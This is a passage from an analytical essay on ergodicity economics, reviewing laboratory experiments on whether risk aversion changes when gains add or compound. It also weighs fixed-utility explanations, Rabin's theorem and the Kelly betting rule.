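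Meder and colleagues then used all the choices to estimate each person's η separately for each day. On average, η was 1.001 higher on the compounding day, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. The most likely values were about 0.15 for adding and 1.15 for compounding, compared with 0 and 1 for a person who maximised growth exactly. All 18 people became more risk averse when gains and losses compounded, and the order of the days made little difference.

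Peters did not help design the experiment and did not know about it while it was running. He wrote beforehand that people might well fail to switch, because most of life involves compounding and a few hours in a laboratory might not change their habits. In that case, he expected using a logarithmic model for both days to work better than using a linear one. The results partly support this. Averaged over the two days, participants chose the logarithmic option in about 61% of the 25 informative choices.

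### Objections to the design

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised an early version of the study. Participants received only a final sum, after ten of their gambles had changed it, but Meder and colleagues applied the utility function to each choice as if it were the only one and paid out immediately. Doctor and colleagues argue that expected utility theory should apply to the final sum instead. They also suspect that participants found the compounding gambles harder to assess, which could have made them more cautious.

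Doctor and colleagues also object to the version of prospect theory that Meder and colleagues compared with the growth-maximising model. Meder and colleagues left out probability weighting, the idea that people may treat a stated probability as if it were higher or lower, because every outcome in the experiment had a probability of one half. Doctor and colleagues point out that weighting still matters in that case. For example, a person might choose between a gamble that pays 90 or 10 and one that pays 60 or 40, both with even odds. If they give the better outcome a weight of 0.4, they value the first gamble at 42 and the second at 48. They would choose the second and look risk averse, even if an extra unit of money is worth the same to them at every level.

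The objection about weighting is correct and weakens the comparison with prospect theory. But it does less to explain the rise in η, because all the gambles had even odds on both days. A person who gave the better outcome a weight of 0.4 would have looked more cautious than they were under both rules.

Critics also questioned what participants had seen and been paid for:

- **Hidden wealth.** Participants had to guess how much they had while they were choosing, and they might have guessed differently on the two days.
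- **Payment for a few choices.** Only ten of the 312 choices affected anybody's pay, so participants played a game in which most gambles had no consequences.
- **Filtered learning sequences.** The researchers rejected any sequence of images that would have taken wealth below zero or above 5,000 kroner.

On the compounding day, the filtering mainly removed sequences with large gains, and on the adding day it mainly removed sequences with large losses. Participants therefore learnt about each rule from unrepresentative outcomes. Meder and colleagues reply that the filtering made the two days more alike. That is a reasonable answer to the objection that the filter created the difference between the days, but only an experiment without the filter could settle whether it did.

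### The 2026 experiment

The successor took years to plan. In *Experiments in ergodicity*, a set of slides from that period, Bonna proposed showing people their results and making every choice count. He warned that this would make it hard to control bankruptcies and payouts, and that emotions might affect the choices. Meder and colleagues had hidden the results partly for that last reason, so that a recent win or loss would not influence the next decision.

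Skjold and colleagues registered their design and main analyses before collecting data. They planned to test between 50 and 150 people and to stop once the evidence passed a set threshold. They recruited 68 adults in Copenhagen, then excluded two who did not meet the entry criteria and eight who failed a test of what the images did. This left 58 people with an average age of 26.

Participants completed both sessions on the same day, with a break of at least ten minutes between them. They began each session by watching 135 image presentations and answering simple questions about which of two images was better for their wealth. Anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right was excluded from the analysis. They then made 160 choices, starting from 1,000 points. A single choice went as follows:

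1. The participant saw their current wealth for two seconds.
2. A pair of images appeared on the left, followed 1.3 seconds later by a pair on the right.
3. The participant had 2.2 seconds to choose a pair. If they missed the deadline, the worst of the images changed their wealth.
4. A coin landed on one of the two images in the chosen pair.
5. That image changed the participant's wealth, and the new total carried over to the next choice.

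Participants received 500 kroner for their time and a bonus of 0 to 5,000 kroner, which averaged about 500. The new design addressed each complaint about what participants saw and what they were paid for.

| Complaint | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden wealth | Participants learnt their total at the end of the day | Participants saw their total throughout, with an update after each toss |
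| Payment for a few choices | Ten of 312 choices changed the final total | All 160 choices did, and the bonus was proportional to the total |
| Filtered learning sequences | Wealth stayed between 0 and 5,000 kroner | Images came up at random without limits, and wealth returned to 1,000 after every 45 |

The rise in η was about the same size as before. For the group as a whole, η was most likely 0.10 under the adding rule, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.27. Under the compounding rule it was most likely 1.06, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.46. At a wealth of 1,000, a person with an η of 0.10 would accept the one-off coin toss, and a person with an η of 1.06 would refuse it.

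Participants could now see their wins and losses, so Skjold and colleagues checked whether these had influenced the results. People might, for example, have kept choosing risky gambles after one paid off. Such habits did not explain the rise in η, and neither did differences in luck, final wealth or the size of the swings in wealth. The rise also appeared in both halves of the choices, so it did not occur only because participants were still learning the images when they started to choose.

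All 58 participants had a higher estimated η under the compounding rule, but this is somewhat weaker evidence than 58 separate confirmations. Skjold and colleagues estimated the group and the individuals together, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average. This is a sensible way to handle noisy choices, and it predicted the data better than treating everyone separately. But it also makes people look more alike, so a few participants whose own choices showed little or no rise could still end up with a higher estimate. The group intervals, which do not overlap, are stronger evidence.

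People who were more cautious than others under one rule also tended to be more cautious under the other. The correlation between the two values of η was 0.44 (interval 0.21 to 0.63), so η in one session accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people in the other. Noise in the estimates may hide a closer relationship. An assistant could therefore use lottery-like choices under an adding rule to help tell a cautious client from a bold one, even if those choices gave the wrong level of caution for compounding investments.

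Participants also filled in two questionnaires about their willingness to take risks, one of which asked about areas such as health, ethics and recreation. Their answers barely predicted η in either session. Of all the predictors Skjold and colleagues tried, including age, sex and income, only a person's η in the other session was even moderately useful.

### What the Bayes factors compare

Both Copenhagen teams report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. The threshold for stopping in the 2026 experiment was a Bayes factor of 10.

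Skjold and colleagues compared these three models:

- **Growth model:** people's values of η are spread around 0 under the adding rule and around 1 under the compounding rule.
- **Weak growth model:** each person's η is higher under the compounding rule, by any amount.
- **"Expected utility" model:** each person has a single η, which may take any value but is the same under both rules.

The Bayes factor for the growth model over the "expected utility" model was about 4 × 10¹²¹. It is this large because small advantages multiply over the roughly 18,500 choices that the 58 participants made. Spread evenly over the participants, the Bayes factor comes to about 125 per person. Spread over the choices, the growth model made each observed choice about 1.5% more probable, on average, than its rival did. The evidence against an unchanging η is overwhelming, but the growth model would predict only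 slightly more of the individual choices correctly.

A Bayes factor also compares only the models that the researchers chose to include. Anything that made people more cautious in the compounding session would count against the "expected utility" model and in favour of the weak growth model, even if it had nothing to do with growth. The full growth model is easier to prove wrong because it predicts specific values, 0 and 1, in advance. The estimates came close to both, which is the most striking result of the two experiments, but some other model might predict the same values.

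Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that their "expected utility" model is one specific interpretation of the theory. It makes assumptions that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require. The utility function must be isoelastic, and it applies only to the points on the screen, not to anything the participant owns outside the game. The model also evaluates each choice by the participant's wealth immediately after the next coin toss, without accounting for later choices.

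Dropping the last assumption can change the predictions. The person with an η of 0.6 who looked five rounds ahead had the same utility function in both games but chose differently on the first toss, and this behaviour would count as evidence against the "expected utility" model. The experiments reject only the combination of a single η and decisions made one toss at a time.

### Printed numbers and a clock in Brussels

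In both Copenhagen experiments, participants had to remember what effect each image had and decide quickly. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, used a simpler method, showing participants the actual numbers and putting only some participants under time pressure.

The participants were first- and second-year economics students at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who took part online. They started with an imaginary €1,000 and made 40 choices under each rule, including five easy checks with an obviously better option. The analysis covers only the 81 of 100 students who got at least three of the five checks right under both rules. Students did not see the results of their bets until the end, and the six with the highest final totals won cash prizes.

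In the other 35 choices under each rule, the two bets had the same expected value but different spreads. In a compounding pair, for example, one bet might multiply wealth by 1.3 or 0.8, and the other by 1.15 or 0.95. Both have an average factor of 1.05, but over one good and one bad outcome, the first multiplies wealth by 1.04 and the second by about 1.09. The safer bet always gives faster growth when wealth compounds. When gains and losses add, both bets give the same growth, so someone who cared only about growth would have no reason to prefer either. The researchers could therefore measure caution by counting safe choices, without assuming any formula for utility.

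About half the students saw a clock that counted up from the moment each pair of bets appeared. It set no deadline and had no effect on their winnings. The students with the clock took a median of 579 seconds to make all their choices, compared with 694 seconds for the others.

Under the adding rule, the two groups chose the safer bet about equally often. Under the compounding rule, the students with the clock chose it more often, and the reported probability that so large a difference would arise by chance was about 7 in 100,000. In a later blog post, Vanhoyweghen writes that the students without the clock were close to indifferent between the compounding bets. He suggests that these students had time to calculate expected values, as their economics courses had taught them, while the students with the clock relied on intuition.

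These results give the Copenhagen findings only limited support. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues considered risk difficult to compare across the two rules, so they compared students with and without the clock under each rule. They did not directly test whether the same students became more cautious when they moved from adding to compounding. The reported probability is also likely too low, because it combines answers to 35 pairs of bets as if they were independent, although the same students answered all of them. Because prizes went only to the highest totals, students also had a reason to take risks they would not take with their own savings.

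The students with no time limit are the most relevant group for the assistant with the savings, because they saw the numbers and could take their time, much like someone reading about an investment on a screen. They showed little caution about compounding bets, whereas all the evidence of a rise in η comes from people who chose between memorised images within seconds. The Copenhagen teams also excluded anyone with training in finance, mathematics, economics or similar subjects. Because the experiments differ in training, display, time and payment, they can't show which of these explains the different results.

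### Limits that the new design did not remove

No participant in any of the three experiments could lose their own money. In Copenhagen, the worst result was leaving with only the payment for taking part. This limit matters more for the adding rule, because a run of losses can take a player below zero when amounts are added, but not when wealth is multiplied by positive factors. Meder and colleagues make only one claim about how people treat their real wealth outside the laboratory, which is that the results make growth-maximising decisions seem possible there.

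The 2026 experiment also needed a way to keep wealth within a useful range. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, use simulated players to explain the problem. As the players become richer, those with different utility functions start to make the same choices, so an observer can no longer tell them apart. For example, in the adding-day choice between −321 or +428 and −107 or +107, a player with logarithmic utility prefers the narrower gamble with 1,000 kroner. Above about 1,180 kroner, they prefer the wider one, as a risk-neutral player does at any level of wealth.

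Skjold and colleagues therefore added controls that took effect when a participant's wealth went beyond set bounds, and tried to make them as hard to notice as possible. Without these controls, many of the 160 choices would have provided no information about η, but the controls also meant that wealth did not follow a purely adding or compounding rule. Skjold and colleagues list this, along with the short duration and the absence of real losses, among the reasons participants might depart from the values that maximise growth.

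The spacing of the images in the 2021 experiment creates a further difficulty, because a participant who remembered only their order could seem to change risk preferences between days. The nine amounts on the adding day were equally spaced, and the nine factors on the compounding day were equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the participant ranked the images from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best and always chose the pair with the higher total rank. On the compounding day, they would choose the factors 0.82 and 1.5 (ranks 4 and 7, total 11) over 0.45 and 2.24 (ranks 1 and 9, total 10), as a person with logarithmic utility would. On the adding day, they would choose the wider gamble of −321 and +428 (ranks 2 and 9, total 11) over −107 and +107 (ranks 4 and 6, total 10), as a risk-neutral person would.

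Because the images were equally spaced, this shortcut works for every choice in the 2021 experiment. A participant who knew only which images were better than others would appear to have an η of exactly 0 on one day and 1 on the other. Participants did not always follow the shortcut, since they sometimes chose the logarithmic option in the 25 informative choices on the adding day, but some may have used it some of the time. The spacing was less regular in 2026, so the shortcut would imitate growth maximisation less exactly. However, as Skjold and colleagues note, the test that participants had to pass still required them to know only the order of the images. A clearer experiment would use images with very uneven spacing, or ask people to state how much each image changes their wealth.

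Both Copenhagen experiments covered only two rules. If people adapt to whatever makes their wealth grow fastest, other rules should produce other values of η. Bonna's slides proposed a rule halfway between adding and compounding, in which the square root of wealth changes by a fixed amount, and another under which seeking risk would make wealth grow faster. Skjold and colleagues tested neither, and describe adaptation to other rules as an open question. Such a test would be valuable because, if people took more risk than usual under a rule that rewarded it, a general tendency to be more careful when money compounds would not explain the result.

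### Who has repeated the experiments

The researchers behind the three studies are connected. Oliver Hulme co-wrote both Copenhagen papers, and Peters, whose theory was being tested, co-wrote the second. The Brussels team shares no authors with either paper, but its first author describes ergodicity economics as an inspiration for the experiment. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argued that the ergodicity economics programme misunderstands utility theory and wrongly tries to do without psychology. Members of all these groups responded together in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023), arguing that the two critics had misunderstood the theory and citing the laboratory results as a success for it. The 2026 experiment's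 five authors all signed the reply.

Shared authors don't make the results wrong. The teams published their plans in advance, and sceptics can rerun Skjold and colleagues' analysis because the data and code are public. Skjold and colleagues also applied the same analysis to the 2021 data and to a pilot of their own experiment, and found a similar rise in η in both. But a reanalysis can't reveal a problem with the task itself, and the same laboratory produced all three sets of data.

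No independent group appears to have repeated either Copenhagen experiment in full. Meder and colleagues mention one partial replication from 2019 that tested how well people could tell the images apart after a fifth of the learning time. It found no strong evidence that one rule's images were harder to learn than the other's. This makes poor learning a less likely explanation for the difference, but the replication did not measure risk aversion.

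## The view that one fixed utility function is enough

The Copenhagen experiments rejected a model in which each person has one η and judges every toss by itself. Defenders of the fixed-utility view can keep the single η and drop the toss-by-toss judgement. In this version, a person's utility function gives a value to each amount of money they could end up with, and a choice along the way matters only because it changes how likely those final amounts are.

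A one-off lottery also ends in a final amount, so it can measure the same function. Repeated decisions require more calculation but no new preference. The person, or an assistant acting for them, starts with the last round and works out the best choice for every amount of wealth they might have by then, then uses those results to find the best choice in the round before, and so on back to the present. Economists call this backward induction.

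One attraction of the view is that it distinguishes a single gamble from a sequence of gambles, as an economist points out in the blog post *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021). With $1,000 at stake, a person with an η of 0.4 values one toss of the compounding coin at about $1,010 and a binding commitment to two tosses at about $1,019. A person with an η of 1 values one toss at about $949 and the commitment to two at $900. Neither person needs to know what would happen over an endless series of tosses to arrive at these values.

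### Samuelson's colleague

The best-known puzzle about repeated gambles comes from Samuelson (1963), who describes in *Risk and Uncertainty* how he offered some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One refused, explaining that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept if he could make 100 such bets. Those 100 bets would gain $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

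Samuelson proved that these two answers are inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* explains the reasoning. After 99 bets, only one is left, and the colleague should refuse it because he dislikes single bets. That effectively makes the 99th bet the last, so he should refuse it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet, back to the first.

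The result depends heavily on the condition about wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility accepts Samuelson's bet as soon as they have more than $200, and someone with any isoelastic function accepts it above roughly $200 times their η. Backward induction can then favour starting a series even if the person would refuse a single bet. For example, a person with logarithmic utility and $190 refuses one bet but takes the first of two if they may stop after it. They bet again if a win takes them to $390 and stop if a loss leaves them with $90. This plan is worth about $193 to them, which is more than the $190 they have.

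The colleague's answer is harder to defend if he had to commit to all 100 bets in advance, because a person with an isoelastic function who refuses one bet at their current wealth also refuses any fixed number of them. The proof writes the isoelastic function as a mixture of exponential functions, under which a person's decision about a given bet doesn't depend on their wealth. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, examines preferences of this class, where people become more willing to take a fixed bet as they get richer.

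With some other utility functions, a person can reject one bet but accept a sequence of them. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, describes a dispute between researchers who looked for conditions that would rule this out and others who thought it foolish to turn down a long series of good bets because of expected utility theory. According to Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, Ross showed that this pattern of choices doesn't violate the theory.

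So the colleague may have been consistent, but a utility function over his total wealth probably doesn't explain his refusal. If he had $20,000, an isoelastic function would need an η of nearly 100 to make him turn down the single bet. He himself explained that he felt losses more than gains. Lawson notes that Benartzi and Thaler later attributed his answer to myopic loss aversion, which combines feeling losses more strongly than gains with a habit of judging gambles one at a time.

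Suppose a dollar lost counts two and a half times as much as a dollar gained. A bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100 then scores half of 200 minus half of 250, or −25. Two such bets judged together can win $400, win $100 or lose $200, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and they score +25. This person refuses the two bets when they are offered separately but accepts them as a package. A function of final wealth can't produce this pattern if the final amounts and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

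### The charge of static analysis

Doctor and colleagues call the 2021 analysis "static" because it evaluated each choice separately instead of by its effect on the final payment. Applying expected utility theory correctly would mean working out the probability of each final payment for every possible set of 312 choices, then picking the set with the highest expected utility.

Doctor and colleagues accept that no participant could have done this. The calculation would be too demanding even with full information, and the participants did not know which gambles were coming. Doctor and colleagues therefore explain the results by ambiguity, economists' term for not knowing the probabilities. Many people avoid ambiguous options, and the compounding gambles may have seemed more ambiguous, partly because people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

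This explanation predicts the direction of the change but not its size. It also became less convincing after a 2026 experiment in which participants could see their wealth and the result of every choice, and η still rose by about as much. Skjold and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two rules in how accurately people identified the better image. But that check only required participants to rank the images, so they may still have found the compounding gambles harder to evaluate.

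Lawson tried to fit the 2021 experiment into several versions of expected utility theory. The single-period version works only if participants choose left or right once, at the start, and then toss a coin for each remaining choice. A multi-period version requires them to know how many choices they will face and to see each outcome as it occurs. Even then, Lawson thinks the calculation is beyond most supercomputers. A more elaborate theory, in which people also care about when they learn the outcome, fits better, but participants must still know the number of choices. An observer can't use any of these versions to identify a person's utility function.

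### How one function can look like two

The static objection matters only if looking ahead would change people's choices. For compounding gambles and an isoelastic function, it often doesn't. Suppose that a person starts with wealth x, that successive rounds multiply it by R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_T, and that the rounds are independent. Apart from a constant, expected utility is the average of final wealth raised to the power 1 − η, divided by 1 − η. That average splits into separate factors:

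average of (x R₁ R₂ … R_T)^(1−η) = x^(1−η) × average of R₁^(1−η) × … × average of R_T^(1−η)

The person's first-round choice affects only the factor with R₁. The later rounds multiply that factor by a positive number that is the same whichever gamble the person picks now, so they can't change which gamble is best. (If η is 1, the logarithms of the factors add up instead, with the same result.) A person with everything at stake in a compounding game should therefore choose as if each round were the last, and an observer who analyses the rounds separately will recover the right η however many rounds there are.

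When gains and losses add, later rounds do affect the choice. Suppose that the person has x now and is sure to gain a further G by the end. They judge today's gamble by what it does to a final total of around x + G, not to x. The later gains act as a cushion, so the person can afford to take more risk today. If an observer counts only x, they will infer approximately

apparent η = η × x / (x + G)

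A person with logarithmic utility, 1,000 in hand and 5,000 still to come has an apparent η of 1,000/6,000, or 0.17. They would accept a coin flip that adds 500 or subtracts 400, but would refuse it if they had 1,000 and no later gains. In practice, later gains are uncertain, so they lower the apparent η somewhat less for someone with an isoelastic function.

One unchanging utility function can therefore produce a high η in a compounding game and a low one in an adding game. Meder and colleagues acknowledge in a supplementary discussion that a person who always maximises the same function of final wealth could appear to have different functions in different settings when an experimenter estimates the function from that person's choices.

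### Whether the cushion was large enough

The cushion can be estimated from the Copenhagen teams' lists of images and their payment rules, although neither team published an estimate. In the 2026 adding session, a participant who always chose the gamble with the higher average would have gained about 31 points per choice, or about 5,000 points over 160 choices, on top of the 1,000 they started with. At the first choice, a participant with logarithmic utility would therefore have had an apparent η of 0.17. The measured value was 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the prediction fits well.

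The fit gets worse as the session goes on because fewer gains remain. The table shows the apparent η of a person with logarithmic utility whose current wealth stays at 1,000.

| Choices still to come | Expected later gains | Apparent η |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 2,500 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 1,250 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 310 | 0.76 |
| None | 0 | 1.00 |

The average apparent η would be about 0.22 over the first half of the choices and 0.50 over the second. Assuming that wealth stays at 1,000 favours the cushion explanation. If the participant's wealth grew as expected, they would have 3,500 points halfway through and an apparent η of 0.58.

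Skjold and colleagues report that the rise in η between the two rules appears in both halves of the choices. This counts against the cushion explanation but doesn't refute it, because a shrinking cushion would still produce some difference in the second half. A better test, which anyone could run on the public data, would use the adding session alone to check whether η climbed towards its compounding value as the end approached. If it did not, a defender could still say that participants didn't know clearly how many choices remained, or that the hidden controls on wealth disrupted their expectations.

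The 2021 experiment is a bigger problem, because only ten of the 312 choices changed anyone's final total. Even a participant who always chose the gamble with the higher average would have gained only about 55 kroner for each choice that counted. For any one of the ten, the other nine would have added an expected gain of about 500 kroner. That would reduce an η of 1.15 to 0.77, but the measured value on the adding day was 0.15. Reducing η that far would have required an expected gain of around 6,700 kroner from the other choices.

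The 2,000-kroner limit on each day's payment could be another explanation. Gains above the limit are worth nothing to participants, so even a risk-neutral person has a reason to be careful. The limit mattered more on the compounding day. A participant who always chose the faster-growing gamble would have finished above it more than half the time, compared with about three times in ten for good play on the adding day. But Meder and colleagues told participants they could keep any money they accumulated, and the quoted instructions don't mention a limit, so probably few people planned around it.

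Meder and colleagues give a different reason for rejecting the multi-period explanation. To work backwards from final wealth, participants would have needed to know how many gambles they would face, which ones, how each turned out, which choices would count and how much money they currently had. They knew none of these. Even if they had, each choice would have involved more than 600 possible branches. Participants had about six seconds between choices, so at a generous estimate of 25 evaluations a second, they could not have searched even one choice ahead.

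The supplementary discussion also cites calculations by Goldstein, who had proposed the multi-period explanation. In his version of the game, looking two rounds ahead lowers the apparent η of a person with logarithmic utility by 2%, to 0.98, and looking four rounds ahead lowers it by about 5%. Meder and colleagues conclude that people with realistic planning ability would behave almost exactly as the static model predicts.

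This argument is convincing against exact backward induction, but to have a cushion, people only need a rough sense that they will win more later. They don't need to search a tree of outcomes, just as an employee can take next month's wages into account without listing everything that might happen at work. The small number of paid choices is a stronger objection, because it limits the cushion however well people plan.

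People's η in the two 2026 sessions had a correlation of 0.44. This is consistent with a fixed utility function, because someone with a more sharply curved function should be more cautious under both rules. The simplest growth model predicts an η of 0 for everyone in one session and 1 in the other, so it doesn't explain any stable differences between people.

But the cushion formula also predicts that η should rise more for more cautious people. With 1,000 in hand and 5,000 to come, an η of 2 falls to 0.33 in the adding game and an η of 0.5 falls to 0.08, so the difference between the sessions should be four times as large for the more cautious person. In the data, the average rise was nearly six times the standard deviation of individual rises. If everyone had the same cushion, the standard deviation of their underlying η would be only about a sixth of the average. People would then have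 almost the same utility function, which is odd for a theory that treats risk aversion as a personal trait. However, the estimation method pulls people's values together, so their true differences are probably larger.

A fixed utility function also doesn't explain why the values of η under compounding came out near 1. On this view, η could have averaged 0.5 or 3, and the researchers happened to find groups close to the growth-maximising value. The 2026 interval is wide enough to leave some room for coincidence, but the growth model predicted a value of 1.

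### Changing the number of rounds

An experiment could test the cushion by varying the number of rounds while keeping the gambles the same. Participants would play several separate games under the adding rule, each starting with 1,000 points. The experimenter would announce the number of rounds before each game, and the first round would always offer the same gambles. If people have a fixed utility function and look ahead, they should take the most risk at the start of the longest games, roughly as in the table. If they maximise growth under whatever rule is in force, their η in the first round should stay near 0.

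Games with only one choice would be especially informative. The experimenter could offer the same final amounts under both rules, such as an even chance of 1,500 or 600 points against a sure 1,000. Someone with a fixed utility function over final wealth would make the same choice in both cases. If people who had just learnt the compounding rule were still more cautious, a cushion could not explain the difference, because there would be no later rounds. They might be following a habit from the longer games, so it would help to vary which games they played first.

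Researchers could test the same mechanism without changing the length of the game by promising participants a payment. Suppose participants with 1,000 points know they will receive another 5,000 after their final choice, whatever happens. On that choice, someone with logarithmic utility should have an apparent η of about 0.17 under either rule. If apparent η differed between the rules, that would again count against the fixed-utility view.

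### Small bets and total wealth

The cushion calculation assumes that people think only about the money in the game. On the fixed-utility view, utility depends on final wealth, which includes savings, property and perhaps future earnings. Counting this other wealth makes it hard to explain why people are cautious about small lotteries at all.

The economist Matthew Rabin turned this difficulty into a theorem. The blog post *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours* illustrates it with an imaginary man called Neville, who refuses an even chance of gaining $55 or losing $50 at any wealth up to $20,000. The only assumption about his utility function is that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to him as he gets richer. The argument then goes as follows:

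1. Neville's refusal means that the 55 dollars he might gain are worth no more to him than the 50 he might lose. The last dollar gained is therefore worth at most 50/55, or 10/11, of the dollar at the bottom of the possible loss.
2. Those two dollars are $105 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh for every $105 of wealth.
3. If Neville has $15,000, the next $5,040 are together worth at most as much to him as 1,143 dollars valued at the rate for his current wealth.
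4. In the other direction, each dollar is worth more than the one above it. Losing $1,500 costs him at least as much as 2,937 dollars at that same rate.
5. Beyond about $20,000, an extra dollar is worth little more than 1% of what it was worth at $15,000. Neville would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000.

Many people might turn down the first bet, but almost nobody would turn down the last. An isoelastic function has the same problem. With $15,000, Neville would need an η of about 27 to refuse the small bet. He would then also refuse any coin toss on which he could lose $400, no matter how much he could win.

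Some readers of the post reply that Neville is unrealistic. A person might refuse to "gain 55 or lose 50" but change their mind once they saw it as a choice between $15,000 for sure and an even chance of $15,055 or $14,950. These readers consider the refusal a mistake that a good adviser would help the person correct. Other readers suggest reasons for refusing that are unrelated to the curvature of utility. People may suspect that the bet is rigged, find it not worth the trouble or expect to blame themselves if they lose. Such reasons can outweigh a few dollars of expected gain but would hardly matter when the prize is $150,000.

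These replies defend expected utility as advice about large decisions, and the post itself calls the theory excellent for that purpose. But the replies also concede that small lotteries measure something else, such as distrust or dislike of losing, which an assistant could not convert into a preference about retirement savings. Utility could instead depend on gains and losses, as in prospect theory, but then it would no longer be a fixed function of final wealth.

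Rabin's theorem does not favour the growth-rate view over the fixed-utility view. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* points out that the theorem applies to any utility function that bends downwards, including the logarithm. A person with logarithmic utility over their total wealth would accept Neville's small bet if they had more than $550.

The same problem affects the Copenhagen results. Suppose a participant in 2021 had 49,000 kroner outside the experiment and counted it along with the 1,000 in the game. To appear to have an η of 1.15 on the compounding day, they would need an η of nearly 60 over their total wealth. The 500-kroner cushion on the adding day would be 1% of that wealth, so their apparent η would barely change between the days. The cushion explanation works only if participants treated the game money as separate from everything else they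 owned. They may well have done so, but then the experiment did not measure utility over final wealth.

### What an assistant would need to know

On the fixed-utility view, an assistant can apply a person's lottery choices to compounding investments only if it knows what the person counted as wealth. Suppose two clients each have $1,000 in savings and give lottery answers that imply an η of 0.4 when the assistant counts only those savings. One is retired and has no other resources, so 0.4 is the right estimate. The other expects to earn another $5,000 and took this into account when answering, so their η over everything they will have is about 2.4. If each later had the chance to put everything they owned into an investment that behaved like the compounding coin, the first should accept and the second should refuse.

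The assistant also needs to know how the investment will develop, including how long the client will hold it and whether they can change their mind. It then has to do the backward calculation for the client. Final wealth may not fully describe what the client wants from the money. Doctor and colleagues point out that people care about what they can spend along the way, for example while raising children, and want to avoid large temporary drops in income. A utility function for a real financial plan would have to cover spending at different times, and a lottery with a single prize reveals little about that.

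The lotteries would have to involve a substantial share of the client's wealth. A person with $100,000 should accept Neville's small bet whether their η is 1 or 3, so the assistant can't infer which value is right from their answer. With an even chance of gaining $20,000 or losing $15,000, the same person would accept if their η were 1 but refuse if it were 3. Few researchers could offer that bet for real money, and none could ethically make participants pay if they lost, so the assistant would have to rely on what people say they would do.

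## The view that risk aversion follows the way wealth grows

On the fixed-utility view, an assistant must know what a client owns, expects to earn and plans to spend before it can apply the client's answers about lotteries to their savings. Supporters of the growth-rate view start with the savings instead, and work out how cautious a person should be from how each gain or loss changes the next stake.

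Peters and Gell-Mann start from the idea that a person lives through only one sequence of outcomes, whereas expected wealth is an average over every sequence that could have happened. They therefore propose calling a choice rational if it maximises the growth of wealth over time. They add that people may choose their gambles but not the rule by which gambles repeat. They consider compounding the more realistic rule for most wealth, because if gains and losses were added to wealth instead, a millionaire and a penniless person would have the same chance of gaining $10,000.

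### From a growth rule to a utility function

Peters and Adamou turn this into an exact criterion. A person should prefer one way of investing to another if the probability that the first has produced more wealth than the second approaches 1 as time passes.

To apply the criterion, they need a single growth rate for each option. When wealth compounds, they can't use the average gain per round because the gains keep growing. Instead, they look for a function v(x) that rises with wealth x and changes by an amount that does not depend on current wealth. They call this function the ergodicity transformation.

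- **Adding:** a round takes x to x + d. Wealth changes by d at every level, so v(x) = x.
- **Compounding:** a round takes x to x × r. The change in wealth depends on x, but ln(x × r) − ln x = ln r does not, so v(x) = ln x.

If rounds are independent and the change in v has the same distribution in each, the average change per round approaches the expected change as rounds accumulate, by the law of large numbers. The option with the higher expected change in v is therefore almost certain to be ahead eventually. Choosing it is the same as maximising expected utility with v as the utility function, which gives an η of 0 when gains and losses add and 1 when they compound.

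The method extends to other rules for how wealth grows. Suppose wealth typically swings by b(x) when it is x. A small swing changes v by about b(x) times the slope of v at x, so the slope must be proportional to 1/b(x) for the change to be the same size at every level of wealth.

| Swings in wealth are proportional to | Ergodicity transformation | η |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the same at every level) | x | 0 |
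| √x | √x | 0.5 |
| x | ln x | 1 |
| x² | −1/x | 2 |

Under the square-root rule, for example, a coin flip might add 10 to the square root of a person's wealth or subtract 10 from it. A person with 900 moves to 1,600 or 400, and a person with 1,600 moves to 2,500 or 900. The stakes grow with wealth, but less than in proportion. Peters and Adamou also describe a rule that makes swings shrink as people get richer. Under that rule, anyone who reaches high wealth tends to stay there, so risk seekers grow richer faster than cautious people.

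Some kinds of wealth have no ergodicity transformation. In Peters and Adamou's framework, one exists only if average growth is related to the size of the swings in a particular way. Even a steady wage paid into an investment account breaks this condition, because the swings are then proportional to wealth but the average growth is not.

Uncertain timing causes a different problem, as *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) explains. Suppose a payment of 100 arrives after either one year or three, with equal probability, and the wait then starts again. The two rates are 100 and 33 a year, which average 67. But over many repetitions, the person receives an average of 200 every four years, or 50 a year. The amount is always 100, so no transformation of money can make the two averages equal.

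### Kelly's betting rule

For compounding bets, the growth-rate view leads to the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. If a gambler stakes a share f of their wealth on each toss of the compounding coin, one head and one tail together multiply that wealth by

(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²

This is largest when f is a quarter, the share the Kelly criterion recommends. When f is a half, it equals 1, so a player with ordinary luck breaks even. At any higher share, that player loses money.

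Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, writes that the Kelly rule maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach large, distant goals. Its main drawback, he writes, is that the bets can be extremely large when the odds are very good. For a bet with a 99% chance of doubling the stake and a 1% chance of losing it, the rule is to stake 98% of one's wealth.

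### What a learner would have to find out

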